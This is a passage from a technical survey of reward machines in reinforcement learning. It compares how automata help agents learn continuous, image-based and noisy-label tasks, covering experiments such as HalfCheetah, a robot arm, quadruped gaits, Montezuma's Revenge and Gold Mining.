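An agent needs to know what remains of its task, as well as the task itself. In Vaezipoor and colleagues' avoidance tasks, the agent with the original formula and a recurrent memory scored 0.32, while the agent that received the remaining formula, also through a recurrent encoder, scored 0.89. Both had a full description of the task and the same reward, given only at the end. Dense reward therefore played no part in the difference, most of which must come from tracking progress.

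The network needs little information about the task when something else tracks its progress. The next-events agent scored 0.88 on the same tasks when given only a list of which letters would currently help or harm. Providing the rest of the formula made the agent somewhat faster and, on longer avoidance tasks, considerably more reliable.

Progress tracking without extra rewards works only if the agent sometimes finishes a task by chance. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested this by training one network on up to ten XLand-MiniGrid tasks at once. An agent given the state instructions but no extra rewards learned little, and its performance fell quickly as they added tasks. An agent given only the rewards could learn several tasks but struggled because it did not know which subgoal was active. Only the agent given both maintained its performance on ten tasks. These results are for the training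 tasks, so they explain how the agent learns many tasks but do not directly measure its performance on new ones.

Dense reward may also explain why two of the studies disagree. In Vaezipoor and colleagues' zone experiments, the next-events agent failed to finish many tasks in time, but GenZ-LTL, which also works on one subgoal at a time, beat every method that looks further ahead. The next-events agent received a reward only for completing the whole formula, while GenZ-LTL received one for every subgoal. GenZ-LTL also had a safety constraint and a simpler observation, neither of which comes from the automaton. In an ablation with a forbidden zone between the robot and its target, Guo and colleagues found that the constraint alone made the agent safer than DeepLTL, and that the simpler observation improved the agent further.

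The automaton matters less than the results might suggest. GenZ-LTL doesn't use one during training. It samples a subgoal at random, gives a reward of 1 when the agent completes it, and then samples another. DeepLTL similarly trains on random sequences of subgoals. At test time, the automaton breaks an unfamiliar formula into subgoals and tracks which ones are complete. LTL2Action tracks progress by rewriting the formula, without building an automaton.

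None of these studies includes a comparison with an agent that receives a full description of the task and a reward for every stage, but no indication of the current stage. The closest is Azran and colleagues' agent with full context and reward shaping, which did badly on the pick-up and drop-off task with changing locations until it also received a label from the automaton.

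## Learning the underlying control in continuous and image-based tasks

An automaton specifies which event should come next, but the agent still has to learn the movements that bring it about. DeepLTL's failures with the four-legged robot showed that this can be difficult, and it gets harder when the robot has more joints or has to work from images. Researchers have nevertheless reported large speed-ups from reward machines in physics simulators, with camera images and in an Atari game. Almost all of these were on tasks the agent trained on, so they are evidence about learning rather than transfer.

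### The work between two transitions

The Coffee automaton reaches its reward after two transitions, which the agent in the office completed in four steps, choosing among four moves each time. A simulated robot that runs back and forth between two points also needs two transitions per lap, but at the speeds reported below, each transition takes about 55 steps, and at every step the agent sets the force on six joints. The robot in the gait experiments has twelve joints. If each joint had only five possible positions, there would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, combinations at every step. Similar commands have similar effects, so a neural network does not have to try them all, but it still needs far more experience than a table with four actions per cell.

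The invented numbers below, in environment steps, illustrate how this changes the usefulness of an automaton. Both tasks have four events in a fixed order.

| | Grid | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the order of events | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Learning to bring about the four events | 20,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Total without an automaton | 120,000 | 4,100,000 |
| Saving if an automaton supplies most of the order | 90,000 (75%) | 90,000 (2%) |
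| Saving if the agent already has all four skills | 20,000 (17%) | 4,000,000 (98%) |

The automaton saves the same number of training steps in both tasks, but those steps make up three quarters of the training in the grid task and almost none of it in the locomotion task.

Adding the two difficulties together is reasonable only if the agent receives useful rewards while it learns to move. If the only reward comes at the end, they multiply. If an untrained agent brings about the next event in one episode out of ten, it completes all four in one episode out of 10,000. If harder control lowers the rate to one in a hundred, it completes all four in one episode out of 100 million. An agent rewarded for each event would get its first reward after about 10 episodes in the easier case and 100 in the harder one. Harder control can therefore make the automaton almost irrelevant if the flat agent still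 finds rewards, or indispensable if it never does. Counterfactual experience, shaping or a separate reward for each stage can make rewards more frequent, but adding the automaton state to the input does not.

The bottom row of the table matters most for transfer. Methods that transfer only the values of automaton transitions, such as automaton distillation, can help a student learn faster in a continuous task, but the student still has to learn the movement itself. Reusing a stored policy or a trained network could save far more training in locomotion than in a grid, if the old skills still work in the new task.

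### Moving balls and a running robot

Toro Icarte and colleagues' water world is a box of coloured balls that move at constant speed and bounce off the walls. The agent accelerates in one of four directions and has to touch balls in a given order. The ten tasks range from "red then green" to three colours in strict order, where touching the wrong colour means failure. Positions and velocities are real numbers, so the agents can't store a value for every state and action in a table. They used double DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units.

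Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each method twice on each of ten random maps. In one experiment, they trained a single network on all ten tasks, and in another, they trained the agent only on red, green and blue in strict order. Counterfactual experience (CRM) produced the best policies in both. The baseline was double DQN over product states, so memory does not explain CRM's advantage. As in the office world, the multitask experiment included no new tasks.

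They also tested a hierarchical method, HRM, which learns one policy for each transition of the automaton and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. In the multitask experiment, HRM learned faster than CRM at first but ended up with worse policies, for the same reason that the separate policies did worse in the coffee corridor.

Reward shaping had helped CRM and Q-learning in the grids, but it reduced the performance of every method in the multitask water world. This may be because the shaping potential ignores the time between automaton transitions. Suppose the agent needs one more ball and is 30 steps away from it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value is $0.9^{29} \approx 0.05$, while the automaton's value is 1. Shaping with $\Phi = -v$ adds that 1 to every value the network has to learn for this stage, but doesn't change the small differences between good and bad actions. A network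 may have trouble learning these differences on top of such a large constant.

The hardest control problem in the study uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional running robot with six joints. In the first task, the robot runs back and forth between points A and B for 1,000 steps. It earns a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap and pays a small penalty for using force. Over 20 runs, CRM reached an average of 9 laps and HRM about 6. With HRM, the robot ran at full speed into each point and overshot it, whereas with CRM it learned to brake before turning. The baseline was DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, with the automaton state in its input. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained it for 30 million steps, over three days of computation, and it did no better than random.

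Here the flat agent never finds a useful reward. A robot that wanders past A or B at the wrong stage learns nothing from the lap reward, but CRM also computes what the robot would have earned at the other stage. The second task removes this advantage. The robot earns 1,000 only on reaching F, and it cannot get there without passing B, C, D and E. It is therefore always at the last stage when it reaches F, and the synthetic experiences add no new rewards. CRM reached F in about 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. HRM, which rewards its policies at every point, reached F in fewer than 90. Both agents had the same automaton, so the difference comes from how each method used it.

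The extra computation also varies widely. In single-task water world, CRM took 3.4 hours and the baseline 3.1. With ten tasks, the baseline still took 3.1 hours, but CRM took 23.4 and HRM 37.1 because they generate experiences for every stage of every task. In the HalfCheetah lap task, CRM was faster than the baseline, at 6.4 hours against 7.7.

### A robot arm with a camera

A memoryless agent lacks information it needs on Coffee. Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020) chose tasks without this problem in *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*. Their simulated arm works from an overhead colour image of 320 by 160 pixels, which shows how much of the task is complete. In one task the arm stacks one red block on another, and in the other it places each of three coloured blocks in its own compartment. In the three-block task, the flat agent's input also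 indicates the colour of the block in the gripper.

Each action is a "pick" or "place" at a chosen pixel, which gives about 102,000 possible actions. A depth camera supplies the height. Each automaton transition takes one action, so stacking takes two actions and placing three blocks takes six. The agent learns where to put the gripper, but not how to move the arm's joints to get there.

Camacho and colleagues built the automaton from demonstrations, using hard-coded detectors for facts such as "the red block is on the table". They then compared four agents over ten runs each:

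| Agent | Input | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Image | Only at the goal |
| DQN with shaping | Image | Shaped |
| DQN with automaton state | Image and automaton state | Only at the goal |
| Combined agent | Image and automaton state | Shaped |

Plain DQN failed to learn good policies even for stacking. The values learned by the shaped agent without the automaton state suggest why. It assigned almost the same value to picking up a red block as to placing something on it, although the right action depends only on whether one or two blocks are on the table. The same network easily learned to classify images by automaton state when Camacho and colleagues trained it to do so. The image therefore contained the information and the network was large enough to extract it, but learning from rewards did not lead it to do so. When the agent was given the automaton state, it no longer had to learn to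 extract it from the image.

On the three-block task, the automaton state without shaping gave no benefit. Shaping alone helped a lot, and combining the two helped most. Camacho and colleagues report that the combined agent needed 200 training batches to reach an acceptable success rate, while the agent with shaping alone needed 1,500. Their conclusion gives the first figure as "less than 2000", which looks like a misprint. The pattern fits the multiplying difficulties described above, since an agent is much less likely to take six correct actions by chance than two.

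Shaping may have worked here but not in the water world because each transition here takes exactly one action. Camacho and colleagues set the potential to $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of transitions left. A correct action then earns $\gamma \cdot \gamma^{d-1} - \gamma^d = 0$, and one that changes nothing earns $-(1-\gamma)\gamma^d$. The optimal values are all zero, which they argue makes training a large network more stable. Their proof that these values are zero covers only tasks in which a single action can reliably cause each transition, a condition few locomotion tasks satisfy.

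The advantage also depends on the demonstrations, which filled half of every training batch. Without demonstrations, the agent with the automaton state but no shaping did best on stacking, though its results varied widely. Ten demonstrations improved the combined agent considerably, and its performance peaked at about 100.

Hand-written detectors may be impractical for other objects and camera positions. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) infer both the events and the automaton from visual demonstrations, without predefined propositions. They report that an agent can learn an optimal policy from the resulting automaton. This would make reward machines easier to use with images, but the result again covers only learning the demonstrated task.

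### Gaits from a two-state automaton

A trotting robot lifts diagonal pairs of feet in turn, so when all four feet are on the ground, the pair it should lift next depends on which pair it lifted last. *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies* (DeFazio and Zhang, 2021) uses a two-state automaton to keep track of this. The propositions record which feet are in the air, and the automaton changes state when the robot lifts the required pair at least 5 cm. Replacing the two pairs turns the trot into a pace, in which the legs on each side move together, or a bound, in which the front and back legs alternate.

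The robot was a simulated Unitree A1. The policy received 35 numbers, including joint angles, velocities and foot heights, and set target angles for twelve joints 24 times a second. The reward at each time step was normally the distance travelled minus an energy penalty, but a step that completed a required pose earned $10{,}000 \tanh(\Delta x)$, where $\Delta x$ is the forward movement in metres. Moving 2 cm therefore earned about 200 if it completed a pose and at most 0.02 otherwise.

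DeFazio and Zhang trained each agent for five million steps, with five runs per gait, using SAC, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. Four baselines lacked the automaton state. One received no reward for gait, while the other three received the same gait reward as the automaton agent:

- The "naive" agent received only the current robot state.
- The "three-step" agent received the last three robot states.
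- The "augmented" agent received the current state and the labels for its feet.

The automaton agent learned faster and completed more of the required pose changes than the other agents, except in pacing, where the augmented agent was about as good. It did not travel the furthest, which is unsurprising given the large reward for a correct pose.

These results mainly show the value of memory. The automaton agent used standard SAC on product states, without counterfactual experience or planning. Its only extra information was a single bit recording which pose came last. Three states at 24 per second cover about an eighth of a second, which may be too short to include the previous pose. The foot labels added little to the foot heights that every agent already had. Pacing may have been an exception because it rocks the body from side to side, so the roll angle in the robot's state could indicate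 which side it lifted last.

A later version of the work, *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules* (DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang, 2024), added gaits, two of them new, and ran the learned policies on a real robot. The hardware runs show that the policies are usable outside the simulator, but they test a change of dynamics with the same gait rather than whether a robot that can trot and pace can learn to bound. Atasever, Bakirci and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, also object that Markovian rewards give no explicit control over gait. They specify gaits in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for measurements that change over time, with constraints on safety and leg synchronization.

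### Montezuma's Revenge

In the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, climb down another ladder and jump over a skull to reach a key. The key earns 100 points, opening a door with it earns another 300, and nothing before the key earns any. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent on this room from four consecutive screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. The labels record which object the player's character is touching, and the paper assumes that an existing image-segmentation method can pick out the objects. The agent also learns the automaton from its own exploration.

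DeepSynth trains a separate DQN for each automaton state and gives the agent a bonus the first time it touches each object in an episode. It learned to open the door, while plain DQN made no progress. Earlier methods that learn reward machines also failed, as did DeepSynth without the bonus, so an automaton without intermediate rewards was not enough in this game.

No experiment tests the converse, a bonus for new objects without an automaton. The closest comparison is h-DQN, a hierarchical agent that also creates its own exploration rewards. It found the door after two million steps, while the FeUdal network, another hierarchical method, took 100 million. Hasanbeig and colleagues claim to need two orders of magnitude fewer iterations than existing approaches, but the size of any reduction depends heavily on which of these agents is the baseline.

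They also claim that the bonus cannot change the optimal policy because it is potential-based, but its terms do not cancel. Their potential is positive when the agent arrives at a new object and zero when it leaves, because the object is then no longer new. The agent therefore keeps the bonus, and if the bonus were large, a detour to touch more objects could increase its total reward. They avoid this in practice by making the game's own rewards much larger.

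Hasanbeig and colleagues also ran 22 smaller tasks, averaging over ten runs, which give a rare view of how the gain changes with the size of the environment:

| Task | States in the environment | DeepSynth, episodes to converge | DQN, episodes to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one region | 120 | 10 | 10 |
| Reach one region | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Reach one region | 1,600 | 30 | 30 |
| Visit four regions in order | 120 | 80 | timed out |
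| Visit four regions in order | 400 | 100 | timed out |
| Visit four regions in order | 1,600 | 120 | timed out |

When the task had only one stage, the automaton made no difference at any environment size, and larger environments slowed both agents equally. With four regions, DQN failed to converge at every size, which suggests that the number of stages was the obstacle. An agent that receives only its current location would lack the necessary memory anyway. DQN timed out on ten of the 22 tasks.

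### Faster learning and transfer

The table covers the main continuous and image-based experiments.

| Experiment | New task or faster learning? | Source of the labels | Did the flat baseline have the automaton state? | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water world, Toro Icarte and colleagues | Faster learning of one task, or of ten practised together | Simulator | Yes | 20 |
| HalfCheetah, Toro Icarte and colleagues | Faster learning of one task | Simulator | Yes | 20 |
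| Robot arm, Camacho and colleagues | Faster learning of one task | Hard-coded detectors in simulation | No for plain DQN; yes for one variant | 10 |
| Gaits, DeFazio and Zhang | Faster learning of one gait | Simulator | No, but one baseline had the labels | 5 per gait |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Hasanbeig and colleagues | Faster learning of one task | Assumed image segmentation | No | Not stated |

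These results suggest that the mechanism works beyond grids. HalfCheetah is the best evidence because the experiment had 20 runs and the baseline had the same automaton state, yet the baseline completed no laps while the tested method completed nine. The robot arm results show that an automaton can help even when the task needs no memory. ARM-FM's single-task results with a simulated arm and a three-dimensional world also support using the mechanism beyond grids, but the baselines were weaker.

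The same table contains no test on a new task. Toro Icarte and colleagues write that it is unclear how to learn a policy that generalises to unseen reward machines. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest reusing their trained modules for transfer but do not try it. The later experiments with zone navigation and the image-based game tested new tasks but did not measure the gain over a flat agent.

The single-task results therefore show that automata can speed up learning in continuous and image-based tasks, but the size of any transfer gain there is largely unknown, because an automaton that helps an agent find its first reward may add little once the agent can already move. HalfCheetah would suit a transfer test, since a robot trained to run laps between A and B already has most of the control needed to reach F, but Toro Icarte and colleagues trained the two tasks independently. Comparing an automaton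 agent trained on laps with a flat agent given the same training and a description of the new task would show how much of any reduction in training comes from the automaton and how much from knowing how to run.

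## Reading the automaton's events from noisy or partial observations

In nearly all the experiments so far, the simulator or a hand-written rule reported each event correctly. A working robot would have to detect events with a camera or another sensor, and it would sometimes misread them. The automaton state depends on earlier events, so one misreading can leave the agent with the wrong automaton state for the rest of the episode. Researchers have measured how much these errors hurt performance and have tried several ways of tracking the state under uncertainty. Most of their experiments use a single task, but the tracking method also affects what an agent can reuse on a new task.

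### One wrong label

Suppose the detector wrongly reports coffee at the start of the Coffee task. The agent's copy of the automaton moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$, so the agent walks to the office without coffee and receives no reward. Its copy then enters the accepting state, which it cannot leave, so even perfect labels after that would not correct the error.

A missed event is easier to repair. If the detector overlooks the coffee machine, the agent's copy of the automaton stays in $u_0$, and the agent can take two steps to move away and come back for a second reading. This works only if the second reading can differ from the first. If poor lighting hides the machine every time, the agent will keep going back without detecting it.

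In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) measured how much corrupted labels hurt agents in two small worlds, each with three rooms joined by a hallway. In CookieWorld, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms. The agent has to find and eat it, but sees only the room it is in. In SymbolWorld, the first room shows a symbol and sometimes an arrow, which indicate what to collect and where. They trained ten agents per world with correct labels and a correct hand-written automaton, and corrupted the labels only at test time. At each step, with a probability called the noise level, they removed one proposition from the label or replaced it with a random one.

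| Noise level | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.28% | 99.91% |
| 10% | 84.24% | 99.30% |
| 30% | 61.35% | 96.58% |
| 50% | 45.18% | 92.87% |

Most wrong labels did no harm. A successful run in CookieWorld takes about 36 steps, so if noise can alter the label at every step, about 30% of episodes contain at least one altered label at the 1% noise level, but fewer than 2% of episodes failed.

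When the agent failed in CookieWorld, it always ran out of time, although it could have pressed the button again for a new cookie. Its failures in SymbolWorld all came from collecting a wrong symbol. If noise alters the first reading of the instruction, the agent pursues the wrong goal even when every later label is correct, so one error at that point would be enough to ruin an episode. Random noise seldom hits that reading, which helps to explain the high success rates.

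### Gold, pyrite and repeated digging

Li and colleagues study a harder kind of error that repeats whenever the agent returns to the same place. In their Gold Mining problem, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that the robot cannot reliably tell from gold. The robot knows its position, but its only information about a cell's contents is a fixed probability that digging there yields gold. It is 0.6 for one of the pyrite cells and 0.3 for another cell.

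The simplest tracking method, which Li and colleagues call Naive, counts a dig as gold if the probability of gold is at least 0.5 and as not gold otherwise, then updates the automaton as if that answer were certain. After one dig at the 0.6 cell, the robot's copy of the automaton moves to the "has gold" stage, and the robot leaves for the depot with pyrite.

Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps a belief instead, meaning a probability for every automaton state. Let $\tilde u_{t-1}(u')$ be the belief in state $u'$ before the step, and let $M_t(\sigma)$ be the probability that the detector gives to the label $\sigma$. The new belief is

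$$\tilde u_t(u) = \sum_{u',\,\sigma\,:\;\delta_u(u',\sigma)=u} \tilde u_{t-1}(u')\, M_t(\sigma).$$

This method treats every reading as new evidence. If the robot keeps digging at the 0.3 cell, each dig moves 30% of the remaining belief from "no gold" to "has gold", so $b_k = b_{k-1} + 0.3\,(1 - b_{k-1})$, and $b_k = 1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$ digs.

| Digs at the same cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
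| Belief in having gold under IBU | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Correct probability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so repeated digs there all succeed or all fail, and digs after the first add no information. Yet IBU assigns a higher belief to three digs at the 0.3 cell than to one dig at the 0.6 cell. The same formula would be correct for digs at different cells if their errors were independent. One dig at each of these two cells would then give a belief of $1 - 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.72$.

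In a small grid, the designer can correct the calculation by counting only the first dig at each cell. That does not work for images from a moving robot's camera, because no two are exactly the same, yet the robot may misread many similar ones in the same way.

IBU also cannot lower its belief that the automaton has advanced when a later observation shows that it has not. Suppose a coin is hidden under a cup, and the automaton moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ if the coin shows heads. The belief in $u_1$ should be 0.5 before the agent looks and should fall to zero if the agent lifts the cup and sees tails. But the formula can move belief only along the automaton's transitions, and no transition leads out of $u_1$. Li and colleagues use an equivalent example to prove that IBU can give incorrect beliefs in partially observed environments even with the best possible detector.

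Their preferred method, temporal dependency modelling (TDM), skips the individual labels and maps the whole history of observations and actions to a probability for each automaton state. A recurrent network trained on enough examples can learn that a repeated dig adds nothing, or that seeing tails rules out $u_1$. In Gold Mining, they wrote the first-dig-only rule by hand instead of training such a network.

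*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop version of the study, varied the size of the detector's errors in the same mine. The yes-or-no method performed well with small errors but failed as soon as the detector misclassified any cell. For example, if the detector's belief that a pyrite cell holds gold rises from 0 to 0.6, the robot's behaviour doesn't change until the belief reaches 0.5, when the robot starts taking pyrite to the depot. IBU did poorly overall, usually because the robot dug repeatedly in one place. Counting only the first dig made IBU much more robust.

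### Reversing through a red light

Li and colleagues then tested the methods with neural networks in three larger environments. The first two, Traffic Light and Kitchen, are grids with image observations. In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. The penalty for running a red light comes only when the agent returns home. In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer and must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot can't see which ones until it enters the kitchen. In the third environment, Colour Matching, a simulated robot car reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and drives into a portal. The colours come from a set of 18 and change every episode.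 The car has continuous controls, a camera and a laser range sensor.

To train the detectors, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes of random behaviour in each environment, labelled with the true labels and automaton states. That came to 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They then trained the policies with PPO, using the true rewards. The trained policies could run without the true labels.

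Averaged over eight runs, TDM learned about as fast as an agent with perfect labels and ended with similar returns in all three environments. Recurrent PPO, which had a memory but no information from the automaton, made little progress in any of them. The results of the other two methods depended on the environment, and their failures are easiest to recognise in what the agents did:

| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
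|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs at the 0.6 pyrite cell and goes straight to the depot | Digs repeatedly at the same cells | Digs at several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Faces the light and waits for green | Faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |
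| Colour Matching | Solves the task | Solves the task | Solves the task |

The light is red less than half the time, so an agent that must guess yes or no while reversing always guesses "not red". It therefore never records a violation, and reversing is faster than waiting. In Kitchen, the robot's belief that any one chore is done rises as $1 - (2/3)^t$ while it waits outside. After ten steps the belief is 0.98 per chore, or about 0.95 for all three, although the true probability that nothing needs doing is $1/27$, or about 0.04. The robot was still trained on the true reward, which was almost always zero for waiting outside, but this did not make up for its faulty record of progress.

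The Naive agent succeeded in Kitchen partly by luck. From outside the kitchen, it guesses that each chore is not done, which is often wrong but makes the robot go in and look. In Colour Matching, Naive and IBU tracked the stage poorly when Li and colleagues tested them on random driving. The detectors were least certain when the car was almost within reach of a pillar, but the car learned to drive closer, so a trained policy can sometimes avoid the situations that its detector handles badly.

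The comparison with recurrent PPO favours TDM in two ways. TDM's network learned from the true automaton state at every step of the labelled episodes, whereas the recurrent agent had only the rewards. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues also kept training the detectors on data from the policy, to check that hidden information remains a problem even with almost unlimited data, so they used well over 2,000 labelled episodes there. The recurrent agent also learned what to remember from stretches of only four steps, which may be too few to connect a package with a reward at home. Its failure shows that it could not discover the stages without labels, but the comparison did not test how it would do with the same labels.

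Perfect labels can also give an agent information that its observations lack. In the traffic light environment, no image shows the light while the agent is reversing, but a perfect label would still indicate whether it was red. Li and colleagues prove that access to perfect labels cannot change the best possible behaviour when the agent observes the full state, but can change it when part of the state is hidden. If an automaton agent with perfect labels beats a flat agent with only a camera in such an environment, some of the gain may come from the extra information in the labels.

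### What a new task can reuse

Li and colleagues did not test transfer, but they name TDM's reliance on a task-specific model as a limitation. The most reliable method is therefore also the hardest to reuse, though they do not draw this conclusion. A network trained on Traffic Light outputs probabilities for the stages of that task's automaton. If the next task is to collect two packages, the network has no output for "one package collected", and the agent needs a new predictor before it can follow the new automaton.

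A detector for "package" or "red light" does not have this problem. Li and colleagues note in the workshop version that such detectors can in principle transfer to new environments and new automata, as long as the propositions stay the same. However, the two methods that use these detectors, Naive and IBU, each failed in one of the Traffic Light and Kitchen experiments and worked in the other, so a designer who transfers the detectors also has to judge which kind of error the new task will expose.

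The new predictor may not require new data. If the designer has stored the old episodes with their true labels, a program can run them through the new automaton to work out the correct stage at every step, and the predictor can train on the relabelled episodes. But random behaviour rarely gets far into a long task. If it completes a task only once in 10,000 episodes, a set of 2,000 episodes will probably contain no completed run. Li and colleagues give the same warning about rare transitions for TDM in general.

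Part of the network might also transfer. In Colour Matching, TDM's network first estimates the propositions at each step and then combines these estimates with the history, so a designer could keep the first part and retrain only the second. These studies tested neither shortcut.

A general-purpose model can supply detectors without labelled episodes. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rendered pictures of Traffic Light and asked for the colour of the cell containing the agent. With its answers, Naive and IBU tracked the automaton state nearly as accurately as with detectors trained on the labelled data. They measured this on 100 recorded episodes and did not train a policy using GPT-4o's answers. The approach could greatly reduce the work of making detectors for new propositions, but it does not help when the light is outside the camera's view or when errors repeat.

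### Keeping a belief for every cell

Another approach is to be uncertain about the map instead of the agent's progress. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, store a probability for every pairing of a cell with a proposition, such as "there is coffee in this cell". The office world would need $108 \times 8 = 864$ of them. A sensor reports on the cells at every step, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities. Let $b$ be the current probability of coffee in a cell, $h$ the chance that the sensor reports coffee that is there, and $f$ the chance that it reports coffee that isn't. After a positive report, the probability becomes

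$$b' = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}.$$

With $h = 0.8$, $f = 0.2$ and a starting value of 0.5, one positive report raises the probability to 0.80, a second to 0.94 and a third to 0.98. Repeated reports help because they concern a fixed fact about the cell, and they don't advance the automaton by themselves, however many there are. But the rule assumes that the sensor's mistakes are independent. If a poster of a coffee cup causes all three reports, the agent will be 98% sure that the cell contains a coffee machine when it doesn't.

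The agent then treats every proposition with a probability of at least 0.5 as true, much as Naive does. It also has to work out the automaton from its rewards, and wrong labels can make that impossible. In a ten-cell example from Verginis and colleagues, the detector reports an office in two neighbouring cells, but only one is the office. Suppose an agent with coffee enters the wrong cell, then either moves on to the real office or bumps into a wall and stays put. The labels are "office, office" in both cases, but only the first earns a reward. No automaton that reads these labels can distinguish the two.

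When the probabilities have changed enough, the algorithm adopts the new labels and discards its automaton, Q-values and stored counterexamples. Verginis and colleagues prove that if the most probable labels become correct after finite time and the episodes are long enough, the algorithm eventually finds an equivalent automaton and a policy that accomplishes the task. They report that it converged better than a version that never updated its beliefs about the labels. Starting again is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned about moving around. Its beliefs about the labels would remain useful for a new task in the same building, although the experiments do not include one. *Prob-IRM*, a more recent method by Parac and colleagues, also learns its automaton from noisy labels and performed comparably to agents with hand-written automata.

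A table of cells is impractical for images, where the agent needs a detector that can label pictures it has never encountered.

### Learning the detector from rewards

Labelling images takes a lot of work, but rewards also contain information about the labels. If an agent earns the Coffee reward, it must have passed the coffee machine before reaching the office. Neural Reward Machines (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) use this information to train a detector without labelled images. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism and extends it to many tasks. "Sub-symbolic" here means that the agent receives raw observations, such as images, with no list of propositions.

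The method represents the automaton's transitions and rewards as tables of probabilities. A neural network maps each image to a probability for each proposition. The method then updates a belief over automaton states, using the same formula as IBU, and predicts the reward. Because every step is differentiable, the error in the predicted reward can be backpropagated through the automaton to train the image network.

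Suppose an episode has three images: the coffee machine, an empty corridor and the office. The untrained network gives the first image a 0.5 probability of showing coffee and the last a 0.4 probability of showing the office, and treats the corridor as empty. The predicted probability of a reward is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The agent received a reward, so training raises both probabilities.

This episode would fit equally well if the corridor were the coffee machine. Researchers call such a wrong but consistent reading a reasoning shortcut. An episode in which the agent crosses the corridor to the office and earns nothing would rule that reading out, but an agent that rarely earns a reward collects few episodes that can separate the explanations. The original method therefore used shaped rewards, which arrive more often. A later version by Dewidar and Umili (2025) also learns the automaton.

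Pannacci and colleagues keep the sparse rewards and rely on having many tasks. They use one detector for 10,000 training formulas, each with its own automaton. A wrong label that fits the rewards of "coffee, then office" is likely to contradict those of "office, then coffee". The formulas also include prohibitions, and breaking one gives a reward of −1, which is another clue about what the agent touched.

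The policy follows the design of LTL2Action, except that the program updates the formula using the proposition to which the detector assigns the highest probability. Pannacci and colleagues froze the graph network after pre-training, which worked better than continuing to train it while the detector was still unreliable.

### New instructions from images

Pannacci and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer in two environments. The first is a 7 by 7 grid with five kinds of object, two of each, in new positions every episode, which the agent sees as a 56 by 56 pixel colour image. The second is FlatWorld, a continuous plane with coloured circular zones, also observed as an image. In both, the agent trained on partially ordered tasks and, separately, on tasks where it had to avoid one object or colour throughout. The test formulas were longer or had more parallel sequences than any in training.

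One baseline was an otherwise identical agent that received the true labels. The other was a 2020 method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu that, like the agent being tested, needs no labels. It builds a network for each formula out of small recurrent modules, one per proposition and operator. The table gives average total rewards over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Environment and task | Learned detector | True labels | Kuo and colleagues' method |
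|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, partial order, as in training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, partial order, 15 steps deep | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, partial order, 12 sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| Grid, avoidance, as in training | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, avoidance, 5 steps deep | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Grid, avoidance, 3 sequences | 0.962 | 0.964 | −0.012 |
| FlatWorld, partial order, as in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
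| FlatWorld, partial order, 4 steps deep | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.805 |
| FlatWorld, partial order, 2 sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance, as in training | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance, 3 steps deep | −0.207 | −0.175 | −0.250 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance, 2 sequences | −0.185 | −0.152 | −0.299 |

On the grid, having to learn the detector did almost no harm. The detector became accurate within the first million frames, about 5% of training, and the agent then handled sequences three times as long as any it had trained on. The drop to about 0.75 on the deeper avoidance tasks also occurred with true labels, so it must come from the policy. However, these images are fairly easy to label because Pannacci and colleagues centre each one on the agent, which keeps the cell that determines the label in the same place.

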